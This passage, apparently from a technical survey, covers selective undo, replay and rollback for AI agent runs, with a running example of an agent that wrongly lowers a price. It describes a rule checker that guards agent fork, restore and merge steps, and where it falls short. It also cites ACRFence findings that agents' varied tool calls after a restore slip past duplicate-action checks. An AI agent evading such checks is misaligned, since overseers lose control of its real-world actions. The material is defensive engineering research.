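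Merging the two branches brings the mistake back. A standard three-way merge, the kind Git uses, compares both branches with their last common state. If only one branch has changed something, the merge accepts that change. The price is 25 in the common state and the new branch, but 20 in the old branch, so the merge sets it to 20 without reporting a conflict.

Copying single steps, which Git calls cherry-picking, works better. It applies the change made by one saved version to the current branch. The table shows what each choice would do to the files, assuming the agent has not yet acted on the new branch.

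| Item | New branch alone | After merging the old branch | After copying steps 4, 5 and 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 25 | 20 | 25 |
| Wrong report | Absent | Present | Absent |
| Typo fix, currency field and test | Absent | Present | Present |

The last column shows the result that selective undo should give for these files, and the agent can then write a correct report. This requires a separate saved version for every step, and the user has to know which steps to copy. Even then, Git will usually report a conflict at step 5 if the currency field is on the line next to the price, because it treats changes to neighbouring lines as overlapping.

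Most of the agent systems can't do this yet. BranchFS can adopt only one branch, although Wang and Zheng plan to add merging. RaivenTracks can't merge branches either. Shepherd can merge a child branch into its parent, but this carries over the child's effects, including any bad steps. TClone can merge files from several desktops, with a person approving conflicts, but for running programs it can only replace one branch's memory with another's. These tools are built mainly for choosing between whole attempts, while the user in the revenue run wants parts of one.

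### Checking whether a fork, restore or merge is safe

Branches that call outside services can also break rules in ways that comparing files would not reveal. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent buying one laptop for a school. The agent saves a checkpoint, gets approval for one purchase and authorizes payment to a supplier. It then restores the checkpoint to consider a different supplier, and merges that branch into its current work. A system that relied only on the restored workspace might request a second approval or pay both suppliers.

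Their checker decides whether to allow such an edit, using a record that the agent can't alter. It covers six forms:

- a fork into alternatives of which only one may proceed, or into branches that both proceed
- a restore that replaces the current branch, or runs beside it
- a merge that selects one branch, or joins both

The checker first lists every way to finish the task that the rules allow, given what the agent has already authorized. It then removes any sequence of calls that reaches a point where some result is still required and possible but can no longer be completed within the rules. Each removal can make other sequences unsafe, so the checker repeats this step until nothing changes. If any sequences remain, they form the largest safe set, and the system permits exactly those. If none remain, the checker rejects the edit and returns a proof that there is no safe way to finish the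 task.

A software release shows why the repetition matters. Let $x$ be deployment, $y$ approval and $z$ an emergency report. A normal release must follow the order $yx$ and an emergency release the order $xz$, and the team needs both to stay possible. The checker starts with

$$B_0 = \{yx, xz\}.$$

If the agent deploys first, a normal release can only finish as $xy$, which the rules forbid, so the checker removes $xz$, leaving $B_1 = \{yx\}$. An emergency release then has no way to finish, so the checker removes $yx$ too, and $B_2$ is empty. No set of rules can keep both plans available, even though each is safe alone.

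Zheng and colleagues prove that the checker accepts an edit exactly when a safe way to carry it out exists. They also prove that it needs four kinds of information:

- the task's structure and the results it still requires
- which calls refer to the same real action
- what the agent has already authorized and how far each branch has got
- which rules apply to a call that overlaps with the edit

If any one of these is missing, two situations that require opposite answers can look identical. An ordinary agent log would often have this problem. For example, it may contain two requests to approve a purchase without showing whether they concern the same purchase.

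Proofs in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, cover the core of the checker, all six forms of edit and the safety of later calls. Written proofs cover the more general cases and the result about information. In tests with 2 to 128 possible results, the checker took 0.11 to 53.47 ms to accept an edit, though the work can grow exponentially when many calls may happen in any order.

These guarantees require every tool call to go through one trusted system, which must know the possible calls in advance. That is realistic for purchasing but much less realistic for an agent exploring an unfamiliar code project. The checker also enforces rules about calls without checking whether their contents are right. A merge that changed the price back to 20 would pass if it broke no rules.

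## Undoing one step by applying its inverse now

The inverse model changes the present state and leaves the earlier history as it was. In the version Berlage proposed in 1994, the program copies the chosen command into the current state and reverses it there, if that still makes sense. Suppose a user colours a square red, moves it, and then draws a line. Undoing the colour change restores the square's old colour and leaves it in its new place. If the user has since deleted the square, the undo is unavailable. The program adds the reversal to the end of the history as a new step, so the user can undo it too.

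Berlage's mechanism uses only the chosen command and the current state. Berlage argued that this is more natural for users. It also takes little computation, because the program doesn't have to re-run any later steps.

However, Prakash and Knister showed that ignoring the steps in between can produce strange results. Suppose a circle has a radius of 6, step 1 doubles it to 12, and step 2 sets it to 4. The inverse of step 1 halves the radius, so running it now gives 2, which the radius never was. The order of undoing also matters. Undoing step 2 and then step 1 returns the radius to 6, but undoing them in the opposite order leaves it at 12. If step 1 had never happened, step 2 would still have set the radius to 4, so undoing step 1 alone should arguably change nothing.

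### Swapping the step to the end

Prakash and Knister wanted an undo to leave the document as if the chosen step had never happened and all the others had. Their method requires the application to supply three functions:

- $\text{Inverse}(A)$ gives the step that reverses $A$.
- $\text{Conflict}(A, B)$ is true if $A$ and the step $B$ right after it cannot change places.
- $\text{Transpose}(A, B) = (B', A')$ gives the same two steps in the opposite order, adjusted so that the final document is the same.

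Here $B'$ is what the user's second step would have been without $A$. To undo $A$ in the history $A, B, C$, the program swaps it past each later step in turn:

$$A\,B\,C \;\rightarrow\; B'\,A'\,C \;\rightarrow\; B'\,C'\,A''$$

The chosen step is now last, so its inverse is certain to apply to the current document, as in linear undo. Running the inverse of $A''$ leaves the result of $B'$ and $C'$. The program swaps the steps on a temporary copy of the history. It keeps $A$, $B$ and $C$ in the real history and appends the inverse of $A''$.

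The table works through two examples that produce the same text in a different order. Position 0 is the place before the first character.

| | Undoing "abc" | Undoing "X" |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 12345 | 12345 |
| First step | Insert "abc" at 0: abc12345 | Insert "X" at 2: 12X345 |
| Second step | Insert "X" at 5: abc12X345 | Insert "abc" at 0: abc12X345 |
| The same steps, swapped | Insert "X" at 2, then "abc" at 0 | Insert "abc" at 0, then "X" at 5 |
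| Undo of the first step | Delete three characters at 0: 12X345 | Delete one character at 5: abc12345 |

When the user undoes "abc", the X moves from position 5 to position 2, which is where the user would have typed it if "abc" had not been there. The original inverse of typing "abc" would have worked here without adjustment, but the original inverse of typing "X" would not, because it deletes the character at position 2, which is now the "c".

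Now suppose the second step had inserted a Z inside "abc", making "aZbc". Without "abc", the Z has no position between the a and the b, so the program cannot swap the two steps and refuses the undo. If the user has already undone the blocking step, the program removes that step and its undo from the temporary copy and continues. In the worst case, the running time grows with the square of the number of later steps, which should still be manageable for an agent's log of a few hundred steps. The program doesn't use steps before the chosen one, so it can discard old history and still undo what remains.

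Prakash and Knister built the method into DistEdit, a toolkit for group text editors, and found it hard to define conflicts well. At first, they treated any two changes to neighbouring characters as a conflict. If Ann deleted some text one character at a time and Bob then typed next to the gap, Ann couldn't recover any of the text, because her last deletion conflicted with Bob's typing and each earlier deletion conflicted with the one after it.

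Relaxing the rule caused wrong results. Starting from "abcd", a user could delete b and c, undo both deletions, and get "acbd". Changing how the steps swapped fixed this for one order of undoing but broke the other. The eventual solution was to give every insertion and deletion a permanent marker for its place in the text, which settles the order of two changes at the same position.

Some conflicts remain, for example when one user modifies text that another wrote. DistEdit then reports the conflict and lets the user go on to the next older step. Prakash and Knister found this acceptable because people sharing a document usually work on different parts of it. An agent may face more conflicts because it often edits the same file repeatedly, as in many of the failed coding runs that Kim and colleagues examined.

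### Undo that later steps cannot block

Later methods avoid refusing an undo by treating the inverse as if someone had issued it right after the chosen step, at the same time as the steps that followed. Many shared editors already combine simultaneous edits using operational transformation, which adjusts one edit to allow for another. ANYUNDO, an algorithm Chengzheng Sun published in 2000, applies the same technique to undo.

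Cherif and Imine (2015), in *A Constraint-based Approach for Generating Transformation Patterns*, set out the general procedure. To undo $A$ in the history $A, B, C$, the program creates the inverse $\overline{A}$, adjusts it for $B$ and then for $C$, and runs the result:

$$\overline{A}' = IT(IT(\overline{A}, B),\; C')$$

Here $IT(x, y)$ is the version of $x$ that has the intended effect after $y$, and $C'$ is $C$ because $\overline{A}$ already accounts for $B$ by that point. In the example with the Z, the undo succeeds, but the inverse deletes the a, b and c around the Z and leaves "Z12345". *Introducing Selective Undo Features in a Collaborative Editor* (Yu, 2016) gives a more familiar example, in which a user types a misspelt word and then corrects it. Undoing only the typing removes the word but leaves the correction.

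COT, a later method by David Sun and Chengzheng Sun, records which other operations were in effect when each operation was issued. The program can then work out which adjustments an operation needs, even after several undos.

These methods are difficult to get right when every user has a separate copy of the document. Cherif and Imine illustrate this with a switch that is initially off. One user turns it on while another turns it off, and the editor's rule is that "on" wins, so both copies end up on. If both copies then undo the first user's step, one stays on and the other goes off, so the rule works for combining these edits but not for undoing them. Cherif and Imine wrote that every solution proposed in recent years had either a limitation or a known counterexample. A single agent's log is easier because it normally has one copy and one order. The problem returns when several people and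 agents edit their own copies of a document.

Replicated data types (often called CRDTs) avoid most of the position arithmetic by giving each character a permanent identity. Yu built Wyde, an editing system for Emacs, on this principle. It keeps deleted and undone characters in its internal model and records which operations affect them. A character appears on screen only if all the operations on it are visible, so undoing an insertion hides its characters without moving anything. Wyde also records which operations build on others, so it can hide the spelling correction along with the word, a form of cascading undo. In an earlier paper, *A CRDT Supporting Selective Undo for Collaborative Text Editing*, Yu and two colleagues found this kind of structure responsive enough for users. Even so, Yu observed in 2016 that selective undo had almost no practical support in collaborative editors after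 nearly three decades of research.

### Projection in Baseline

Baseline, a research platform by Edwards and Petricek (2025), extends these ideas from text to structured data such as nested lists and database tables. It relies on projection, which takes two operations that start from the same state and rewrites one so that it does the same thing when applied after the other. For example, one operation replaces a 0 with a 2, and the other wraps the 0 in a list. After the wrapping, the first operation becomes "replace the first element of the list with a 2".

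To undo step $a_i$ in a history of $n$ steps, Baseline does the following:

1. It computes the inverse of $a_i$, which leads from the state after that step back to the state before it.
2. It projects the later steps, $a_{i+1}$ to $a_n$, through this inverse. This produces the later steps as they would have been without $a_i$, along with a change $\Delta$ that leads from the current document to the same result.
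3. It runs $\Delta$ on the current document.

To undo a step, Baseline calculates a change to the current state instead of rewriting the history, because other people may already have copies of that history. They can receive the undo like any other operation.

If the inverse and a later step write to the same place, the later step's value stays. In the circle example, undoing step 1 would leave the radius at 4. The same rule would resolve the conflict in the revenue run if step 5 had raised the price from 20 to 22.

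| Way of undoing step 2 | Price afterwards | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Put back the value saved before step 2 | 25 | The undo succeeds and overwrites step 5 |
| Swap step 2 to the end | 22 | The program refuses and reports a conflict |
| Projection in Baseline | 22 | The undo succeeds but changes nothing |

The right answer depends on where the 22 came from. If the agent copied it from a new price list, the price should stay at 22. If the agent calculated it by adding 10% to the wrong price, the price should now be 27.50, which none of the three methods produces. If the system refuses the undo, the user at least learns that there is something to decide.

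Baseline can also follow data through changes in structure. Suppose each task in a task list has one assignee. A user changes a task's assignee from Jack to Jill, and someone then converts the assignee column to hold several names. Under Baseline's rules, undoing the first change puts Jack back in that task's new list of assignees. A tool that compares lines of text would probably report a conflict.

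This precision requires every change to be one of Baseline's own operations, with rules for projecting it through the others. A shell command that rewrites a file doesn't meet that requirement. The rules also depend partly on judgment. Edwards and Petricek say there is no objective test of whether a rule preserves an operation's intention, and their implementation does not yet cover every combination.

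### Local and global undo

When several people edit a document, the program also has to decide whose step to undo. Global undo reverses the latest step by anyone, while local undo reverses the latest step by the person who asks. *Undo and Redo Support for Replicated Registers* (Stewen and Kleppmann, 2024) tested six products: Google Sheets, Google Slides, the online versions of Excel and PowerPoint, Figma and Miro. All used local undo except Miro, which blocked an undo if another user had since changed the same item.

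Prakash and Knister had tried both kinds in DistEdit and found that global undo often confused people. A user couldn't predict what it would reverse, because the latest change might be in a part of the document they weren't looking at. Global undo was useful when everyone was looking at the same passage and taking turns, or when the whole group wanted to return to an earlier version.

A less obvious risk of local undo is that it can erase another user's later change. In the common version that Stewen and Kleppmann describe, it restores the item to its state before the user's own last change, even if someone else has changed it since. If Ann turns a black rectangle red and Bob then turns it green, Ann's undo makes it black again.

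These differences matter more when an agent and a person work in the same file. Suppose an agent lowers the price from 25 to 20 and the person, noticing a problem, enters 22. If the person then uses global undo to remove the agent's change, it removes their own correction instead and returns the price to 20. A local undo of the agent's last change would restore 25 but discard the person's 22 without warning. Miro's approach would keep the 22 and refuse the undo, which seems the safest choice when a person has deliberately corrected an agent.

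This works only if the history shows who did what. If an agent edits under a person's account, its steps may be mixed in with theirs, so an ordinary undo takes back whichever came last. DistEdit tags each step with its user and time, and can find the steps that affected a chosen region. With similar tags, a person could ask to undo everything an agent did to one section after a certain time. But Yjs, a popular library for shared documents, uses global undo by default. Developers can limit undo to changes from a chosen source, such as an agent, but Stewen and Kleppmann found that Yjs then blocks undo once a change arrives from any other source.

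After someone decides to undo the last command, another user may act before they press the button, so that the undo reverses the wrong command. Choudhary and Dewan describe this problem in *A General Multi-User Undo/Redo Model* and let users mark the command they mean. An agent that is still running can add steps faster than a person can read them, so an undo button for agent work should probably name the step it will reverse.

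### Reverting one file or one passage

VS Code already has a simple form of selective undo, which lets the user undo a single pending edit. VS Code's *Reviewing and controlling agent changes* gives the example of ten changes to a file, nine of them right, where the user keeps the nine and undoes the other one. This undo covers only changes the user has not yet accepted, so it helps during a review but not with a mistake someone discovers a week later.

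Git's revert command can undo the change made by an older commit. It applies the reverse of that change to the current files and records the result as a new commit. This is the inverse model with a whole commit as the step. To work out what to reverse, Git needs to compare each file's contents from just before and just after the change. It reports a conflict if later changes overlap with the one being reversed.

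OpenDev's file log stores a copy of the file from before each edit. With that copy alone, a tool can only restore the whole file. This is enough to undo the latest edit, but undoing an earlier one this way would also erase any later changes to the file. If the agent edited the file again, its next log entry holds the content the earlier edit left, as long as nothing else changed the file in between. A tool could compare the two copies and reverse only the difference.

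### Saving what the inverse needs

Files are easy to copy, but an agent's other tools may destroy what their inverse would need. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, give the example of a command that deletes a database. CoAgent therefore divides every tool that changes something into three phases:

1. *Prepare* runs immediately before the action and saves whatever the inverse will need. For the database, this means a copy of its structure and rows.
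2. *Execute* makes the change.
3. *Reverse* is a script that can restore the earlier state without any help from the language model.

A few tools, such as those that send external email or make payments, have no reverse phase. CoAgent delays calls to these tools until it will no longer need to undo them.

Those purposes differ from selective undo. CoAgent lets several agents work on the same live system at once and ensures that the outcome matches what they would have produced by working one after another in some order. If one agent's change arrives too late for its place in that order, the framework reverses the changes that should have come after it, newest first, then reapplies them in the right order.

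Reversing steps newest first matters because a reverse script may restore more than the detail its step changed. On Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, CoAgent reverses a configuration change by reapplying the previous configuration. If a later step changed another setting in the same configuration, running only the earlier step's reverse script would erase that change too. CoAgent's tools therefore provide the inverses that selective undo needs, but no safe way to run one from the middle of a history.

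CoAgent also deletes the saved data once an agent commits its work. This is reasonable for coordinating agents, which no longer need to undo anything by then, but it means the data is gone when a person reviews the run afterwards and could use it.

Someone still has to write the reverse scripts. Lyu and colleagues gave this job to a separate agent, which built tools as needed during 71 tasks that involved diagnosing and repairing faults in cloud services. It produced 25 tools, 12 of which changed something, and it found a working reverse for each of those. With these tools, an agent completed 63 of the tasks, compared with 45 for an agent that used ordinary shell commands. The researchers attribute the improvement mainly to the tools' guidance about what to check, so it doesn't show that reversibility itself helps, but requiring a reverse for each change did not stop the agent from doing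 its work. The tasks covered only one kind of system, and twelve tools is a small sample.

### A saved copy compared with a regenerated undo

When no tool has saved the old state, a user can still ask a language model to restore it. In *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, Wang and Qi (2026) tested how well this works for changes to an agent's system prompt, the standing instructions it reads before every task. The agent handled simulated airline customers. After changing its prompt, they either restored a saved copy of the original or hid the original and had a model write an undo.

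The metric was the share of tasks with the same outcome, pass or fail, as before the change. Even an unchanged agent doesn't score 100%, because its answers vary from run to run, so each result needs its own baseline.

| Method | Same outcome as the original agent | Same measure for an unchanged agent |
|---|---|---|
| Saved copy | 95% | 95% |
| Regenerated undo 1 | 75% | 98% |
| Regenerated undo 2 | 83% | 98% |
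| Regenerated undo 3 | 90% | 98% |

On average, the regenerated undos fell 16 percentage points short of their baseline. The saved copy's result is expected, since the restored prompt was identical to the original. The comparison is limited because the two methods used different sets of tasks, the three regenerated prompts were very similar to one another, and the platform would not have put any of the three into use, since its automatic check rejected them all.

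The experiment also concerned an agent's instructions rather than its actions, but the difficulty should carry over to some actions. An agent that changed a price from 25 to 20 may find the 25 in its context and restore it correctly. An agent that rewrote a page of text would have to reproduce the old wording, and if a summary has since replaced that part of its context, it can only guess. Relying on a model is therefore a reasonable fallback for small changes that are easy to check, but not a substitute for saving the old version.

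Even an exact undo reverses only the change itself. Restoring an old prompt does nothing for customers the agent has already served with the altered one. The altered prompts changed the outcome of 17% of tasks beyond normal variation, but the average success rate barely moved because about as many tasks went from fail to pass as from pass to fail.

### Undoing the wrong price

In the revenue run, an inverse of step 2 that changes only the price field resets the price to 25 and keeps the currency field that step 5 added. Restoring the whole file from before step 2 also resets the price to 25, but deletes the currency field.

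| | Price | Currency field | Revenue in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the undo | 20 | Present | 20,000 |
| Inverse of the price field | 25 | Present | 20,000 |
| Whole-file restore | 25 | Missing | 20,000 |
| What the user wants | 25 | Present | 25,000 |

The field-level inverse gives the best result for the settings file and keeps the other good steps. But both methods leave the report wrong, along with the email that contains it. The report's revenue also no longer matches the price in the settings.

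Swapping steps would not catch this. The price and the report are in different files, so a program that looks for overlapping edits finds no conflict and lets step 2 move past step 3 unchanged. Prakash and Knister's guarantee holds only if the swapped version of step 3 is what would have happened without step 2. For a text edit, the program can usually meet that condition by adjusting a position. But without step 2, the agent would have written a different report, which adjusting positions cannot produce.

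Prakash and Knister considered a similar case, in which one person edits the abstract of a paper and another reads it before changing a different section. They let the application's designer decide whether the two changes conflict. But they favoured Abowd and Dix's principle that a program should not block an undo if the user could get the same effect by ordinary editing. By that principle, the program should allow the undo of step 2, since anyone could open the settings file and type 25.

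The undo is still worth doing, because it corrects the price for later work. It cannot correct the report, because no earlier state contained the figure 25,000. Undoing step 3 as well would only delete the report, which the agent or the user would then have to write again from the restored price.

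## Undoing one step by replaying the history without it

Archer, Conway and Schneider described the script model in 1984 in *User Recovery and Reversal in Interactive Systems*. To undo an earlier command, the program deletes it from the active script, which is the list of commands still in effect. It then returns to the state before that command and reruns the later commands in their original order.

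Suppose the steps $a_1, \ldots, a_n$ took a document through the states $s_0, \ldots, s_n$. Undoing $a_k$ then gives a new state $s'$, which the two models of selective undo define differently:

$$\text{Inverse model: } s' = a_k^{-1}(s_n) \qquad\qquad \text{Script model: } s' = a_n(\cdots a_{k+1}(s_{k-1}))$$

To use the second formula, the program needs only a way back to $s_{k-1}$, such as a checkpoint, and the ability to run each later step again. It doesn't need an inverse of $a_k$. For example, suppose a circle has a radius of 6, step 1 sets the radius to 4, and step 2 doubles it to 8. Replaying the history without step 1 doubles the original 6 and gives 12. An inverse that restores the radius saved before step 1 gives 6, which also undoes the doubling.

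Undo in the script model is therefore meant to give the result as if the step had never happened, while undo in the inverse model is meant only to remove the step's own change from the present state. But replaying the other commands doesn't account for why the user gave them. If the user doubled the radius only because 4 looked too small, the replay produces a radius of 12 that nobody ever wanted.

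Replay can also be ambiguous. *Non-Linear Editor for Text-Based Screencast* (Park, Park and Oh, 2017) describes an editor that lets users replace part of a recorded typing session, for example changing "brown fox" to "black crow". The editor then recalculates the position of every later edit. If a later edit falls inside the text that the replaced part affected, the editor rejects the change, much as Prakash and Knister's method rejects an undo when it can't swap two steps.

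### Why a flood fill needs replay

Many painting commands have no usable inverse later on, which is a reason to choose replay instead. *Selective Undo Support for Painting Applications* (Myers, Lai and colleagues, 2015) describes Aquamarine, a prototype that uses the script model for this reason. The paper's main example is the flood fill, which recolours the clicked pixel and all connected pixels of a similar colour.

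Suppose a user paints a blue T-shirt, flood-fills it with another colour, and then paints other things, including long sleeves. A second flood fill with the old blue can't undo the first, because it would miss any part of the shirt that later painting has cut off and might colour the sleeves too. Restoring the saved pixels would erase whatever the user has since painted on top. Aquamarine instead goes back to the plain blue shirt, skips the fill and repeats the later steps.

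Myers and colleagues built Aquamarine by modifying Pixelitor, an open-source painting program that saved the pixels each command was about to change. Those pixels were enough for linear undo but not for replay, so the researchers also had to make each command store its details, such as the path of a brush stroke or the starting pixel of a fill. A typical agent log keeps each action's arguments but not the data it overwrote, so it seems better suited to replay than to inverse operations.

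To undo a step, Aquamarine reverses everything back to that step and then reruns the later commands. This became noticeably slow on a large image with more than 100 operations. The prototype was not optimized, and Myers and colleagues suggest showing a quick preview on a smaller copy while the program calculates the real result.

A harder problem arises when undoing one step removes the target of a later command. If the user undoes the step that painted the shirt, the flood fill lands on the background and probably colours the whole canvas. The program could refuse the undo, remove the fill as well, or run the fill anyway. Myers and colleagues considered asking the user each time, but identifying the real conflicts required slow pixel comparisons and produced too many false alarms. Aquamarine runs the fill and highlights it in the history as a possible conflict. To find conflicts quickly,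 it checks whether the rectangles around the two operations overlap, and it highlights only commands that alter existing pixels in part of the image, such as fills and smudges.

### What painters expected

Before building Aquamarine, the researchers interviewed nine Photoshop users, four of them professionals. They watched each person work, then asked them to make pictures for an imaginary indecisive boss who kept wanting earlier changes reversed. People who expected a reversal put the item on its own layer, a separate sheet of the image they could hide later. Those who hadn't done so usually started again. Six of the nine said they would use selective undo often or almost every day, and the other three thought layers or saved copies might be enough.

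The interviewers then asked what selective undo should do in two cases. In one, the user draws a star, duplicates it several times, and then undoes drawing the original. All nine participants expected the copies to survive, although a strict replay would have nothing to duplicate. In the other, the user recolours the star before duplicating it, and then undoes the colour change. All but one expected the copies to change colour too, as they would in a replay. When the interviewers pointed out the inconsistency, most agreed that their preference would depend on the situation.

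One rule for copying can't satisfy both expectations. Aquamarine's paste command stores the pixels the user copied and pastes those same pixels whenever it runs again. Pasted stars would therefore remain if the user removed the original, but they would also keep the colour they were copied with if the user undid the recolouring. This may be why seven of the eight people who later tested Aquamarine were surprised by how copy and paste worked, although they agreed that the design was consistent.

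All eight testers understood the script model and generally preferred it. They also strongly preferred a history in which each step has a checkbox to one that adds every selective undo as a new entry. But all eight were surprised when they undid the painting under a flood fill and the replayed fill covered the background. Some wanted the fill to keep its original shape, while most wanted the program to handle the two steps together more intelligently. The tests show that people can follow a short replay. But they were informal, and most people drew only random lines and shapes, so they don't show how well people predict the result of a long replay.

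### Replaying users' requests on a repaired server

Replay has also helped people repair whole computer systems. Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, built an email server that lets its operator recover from a mistake made days earlier, such as a badly configured spam filter. Recovery has three stages:

1. *Rewind* restores all the stored data from before the mistake.
2. *Repair* lets the operator change anything, including the filter or the mail software itself.
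3. *Replay* runs the users' later requests again on the repaired server.

A separate program records each request before it reaches the mail server, so a faulty server can't corrupt the record. Each entry, which Brown and Patterson call a verb, stores what the user asked for instead of what the server did. A request to delete a message, for example, identifies the message by a permanent label, because the server's own numbering changes as mail comes and goes. Replaying the requests lets the repair take effect, whereas copying back the old results would also restore the mistake.

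Some requests depended on what the user had seen. For example, a user may have deleted a message after reading it, but the repair might change what the message said. The server can't determine whether the user would have deleted the new version, so it cancels the deletion, notifies the user and leaves the decision to them. Similarly, if someone tried to create a folder with a forbidden name, saw the error and chose another name, the replay omits the failed attempt even if the repaired server would accept it.

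Brown and Patterson tested the server with simulated traffic from 10,000 users. Recording added 62 milliseconds to the shortest mail deliveries and 484 milliseconds to a typical session of reading mail. They estimated that three weeks of requests would fit on one 120-gigabyte disk. Rewinding took almost ten minutes, mainly because of a workaround that kept later snapshots available. The storage system's own restore took eight seconds but destroyed those snapshots. Replay ran 1.3 times as fast as the requests had originally arrived, so half an hour of peak traffic took about 23 minutes. The experiment involved no human operators, so it measured the time and storage this kind of undo requires but not whether it helps people recover from mistakes.

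### Re-running only the affected actions

The email server replays every recorded change since the mistake, even if the mistake affected few of them. *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2010) describes Retro, a system that avoids much of this work when repairing a Linux computer after a break-in. Retro restores whatever the attacker's action changed and replaces that action with one that does nothing. It then finds later actions that used the changed data and reruns those whose inputs now differ in a way that matters. It repeats the check on anything that used the results of the rerun actions.

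Suppose an attacker called Eve adds an account to the password file, and Alice later logs in. The login program reads the whole file but uses only Alice's entry. After removing Eve's account, Retro repeats the lookup and gets the same answer, so it leaves the rest of Alice's session alone. In one real attack, where an intruder changed the administrator's password, this check reduced the number of processes Retro had to repair from 430 to 1. The check didn't help when an attacker had replaced the login program itself, because every later login had used the bad program. The administrator would have had to redo three sessions by hand.

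Retro repaired the damage from all ten attacks in the tests while keeping the legitimate work. Kim and colleagues say six of the repairs needed no help from the user, but their detailed results show five. In three of the others, the user only had to confirm that Retro could ignore a login or network connection. The remaining two required someone to redo work by hand or decide that it didn't matter.

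On a single processor core, recording enough detail for this slowed a website for submitting conference papers by 35% and more than halved the speed of a busy web server. The logs grew by 4 to 150 gigabytes a day, depending on the workload. Repair could be quick. Undoing a small attack took 0.3 seconds when the log contained little else, and 4.7 seconds when the log was 10,000 times as large.

In one test, the administrator had created Alice's account while Eve's existed, and the command gave Alice the next free user number. Rerunning the command without Eve's account would have picked a different number, forcing Retro to repeat Alice's entire session. The researchers changed the replay so that it first tries to create the account with its original number, and runs the full command only if that fails. When the original number still works, Retro can avoid repeating the session.

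In *Recovering from intrusions in distributed systems with DARE*, Kim, Chandra and Zeldovich extend this approach to attacks that spread between machines, though they describe only an early prototype.

### Repeating an agent's calls or asking the model again

A program can replay a step from an agent's log in two ways. It can repeat the recorded tool call exactly, or it can run the model again to choose what to do. The email server could only repeat what it had recorded, because it couldn't have its users make the past week's decisions again.

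Repeating the recorded calls takes little compute and needs no model, but their arguments may contain the error. In the revenue run, the call in step 3 contains the finished report text, including the revenue of 20,000. If a program restores the price to 25 and repeats that call, it writes 20,000 again. Repeating a good step can also bring back the error. If the agent added the currency field in step 5 by rewriting the whole settings file, the recorded text includes the price of 20, so repeating the call restores the wrong price.

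The outcome of the replay depends on how the agent did the work. If step 3 had run a script that read the price, multiplied it by 1,000 and wrote the report, repeating that command would give 25,000. In Brown and Patterson's terms, the script is a request to calculate the revenue, while the finished text is the result of a calculation the model has already made. The projection that Edwards and Petricek use in Baseline would also keep the 20,000, because it adjusts where an operation writes a value but not the value itself.

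Asking the model again can correct the figure, because the model can recalculate it from the restored price, but it may not repeat the good steps. *Chronicle* (2026), a paper on testing agents with recorded runs, gives several reasons why running an agent again rarely reproduces what it did. A model's output can vary even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness. Tools may also return different information, and retries can change how many times a step runs. In the revenue run, the agent might never notice the typo, and it might email the client again. Experiments in *ACRFence* (2026) showed that agents issue different tool calls after a restore, which lets repeated actions get past checks designed to catch exact duplicates.

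The model may also make the same mistake again. A painting program can skip a step by leaving out one command, but an agent that returns to the state after step 1 has to choose its next step, and whatever led it to change the price may still be there. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 56 of them, the fault lay in a plan or policy that restoring the agent's state would replay. In 35, restoring the state to just before the error would have been enough. A language model made these judgments, so the numbers are rough, but they suggest that a user often needs to correct the agent's instructions as well as remove the bad step. In the revenue run, the user could tell the agent that the price must stay at 25.

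*Chronicle* combines the two kinds of replay. In its cut-point replay, a developer chooses which calls to run again, and the program answers the others from the record. In tests on six recorded failures, replaying everything from the record used no model calls and reproduced each run identically 20 times. The method is meant for checking fixes to an agent's code, so the recorded answers don't need to change any real files. For undo, a recorded step is safe to keep only if the removed step didn't influence it, so the main difficulty is choosing which steps to run again.

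### Recomputing only invalid work in REVISE

Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *REVISE*, make that choice automatically for a related problem, in which a user corrects something while an agent is still working. Their system requires the work to have an explicit structure, with each step linked to the steps whose results it uses. As a step runs, REVISE records which fields it reads, and whether it uses them as data or to decide what happens next. When a value changes, the system finds every step that read it, along with all the steps that follow from those. It then does one of five things with each step:

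| | Affected by the change | Not affected |
|---|---|---|
| Finished | *Recompute* it | *Reuse* the result |
| Running | *Cancel* it | Let it *continue* |
| Not yet started | *Avoid* starting it | Run it as planned, with no special action |

REVISE also recomputes cancelled or avoided steps if the revised task still needs them. Its rule for keeping an earlier result $x$ is

$$\text{reuse}(x) \Rightarrow \text{valid}(x) \land \text{effectSafe}(x).$$

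A step's result is valid if nothing the step read has changed and all the earlier results it used are still current. The result is effect-safe if the system still permits any outside effect the step would have. REVISE checks again before making a result final, in case another correction has arrived, and holds back outside effects until the result passes. If the system can't establish that a result is valid, it recomputes more than it may need to, up to the whole task. Effects it can't reverse need separate handling or stop the run.

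Qi and colleagues compared REVISE with restarting the task and with recomputing everything from the earliest conflict, as in a rewind. They used two existing applications, one built with LangGraph and one with LLMCompiler, a system that runs independent tool calls in parallel. The table gives the average number of model calls per task when REVISE had the records it needed.

| Application | Full restart | Everything from the earliest conflict | REVISE |
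|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 10.0 | 7.8 | 4.4 |
| LLMCompiler | 6.00 | 5.19 | 3.56 |

The savings were smaller by other measures. In the LLMCompiler tests, REVISE used 41% fewer calls than a full restart but only 8% fewer tokens, so the calls it avoided must have been short. In the LangGraph tests, it halved the total model time compared with recomputing from the earliest conflict, but the typical task finished only 6% sooner because many steps could run at the same time.

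All 15,939 test runs reached the result that a restart with the latest information would have given, and none released an outdated output or effect. This is strong evidence that the recovery procedure works when the records are right, but it is little evidence about the quality of the agent's work. In a separate trial on three coding tasks, Qwen3-14B, the model the researchers used, solved none.

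The savings depend heavily on how completely the records show what each step read. In another set of simulated tasks, REVISE had to recompute 50% of the work with a complete record of these reads, 82% with half of that information, and 100% with none. An agent that works without a fixed structure could easily fall into the last case. The wrong price is in the context for every step after step 2, even the typo fix, so a cautious system would have to recompute them all.

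Real tasks may also offer fewer chances to save work than the tests did. Qi and colleagues examined 30 messages that users sent while coding agents were working, and found that 20 were real revisions. Ten of those mainly suited recomputing from some point onwards. Six seemed to leave a separate part of the work unaffected, though the researchers couldn't confirm this from the logs. Selective replay would probably have offered little advantage over a rewind in many of these cases, but the messages were chosen for variety, so the numbers don't show how common each case is.

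### Replaying the revenue run without the wrong price

The table compares three ways to replay the revenue run after restoring the price to 25. The second column assumes that the recorded call in step 5 adds only the currency field. The last column assumes that the system can identify which steps used the price.

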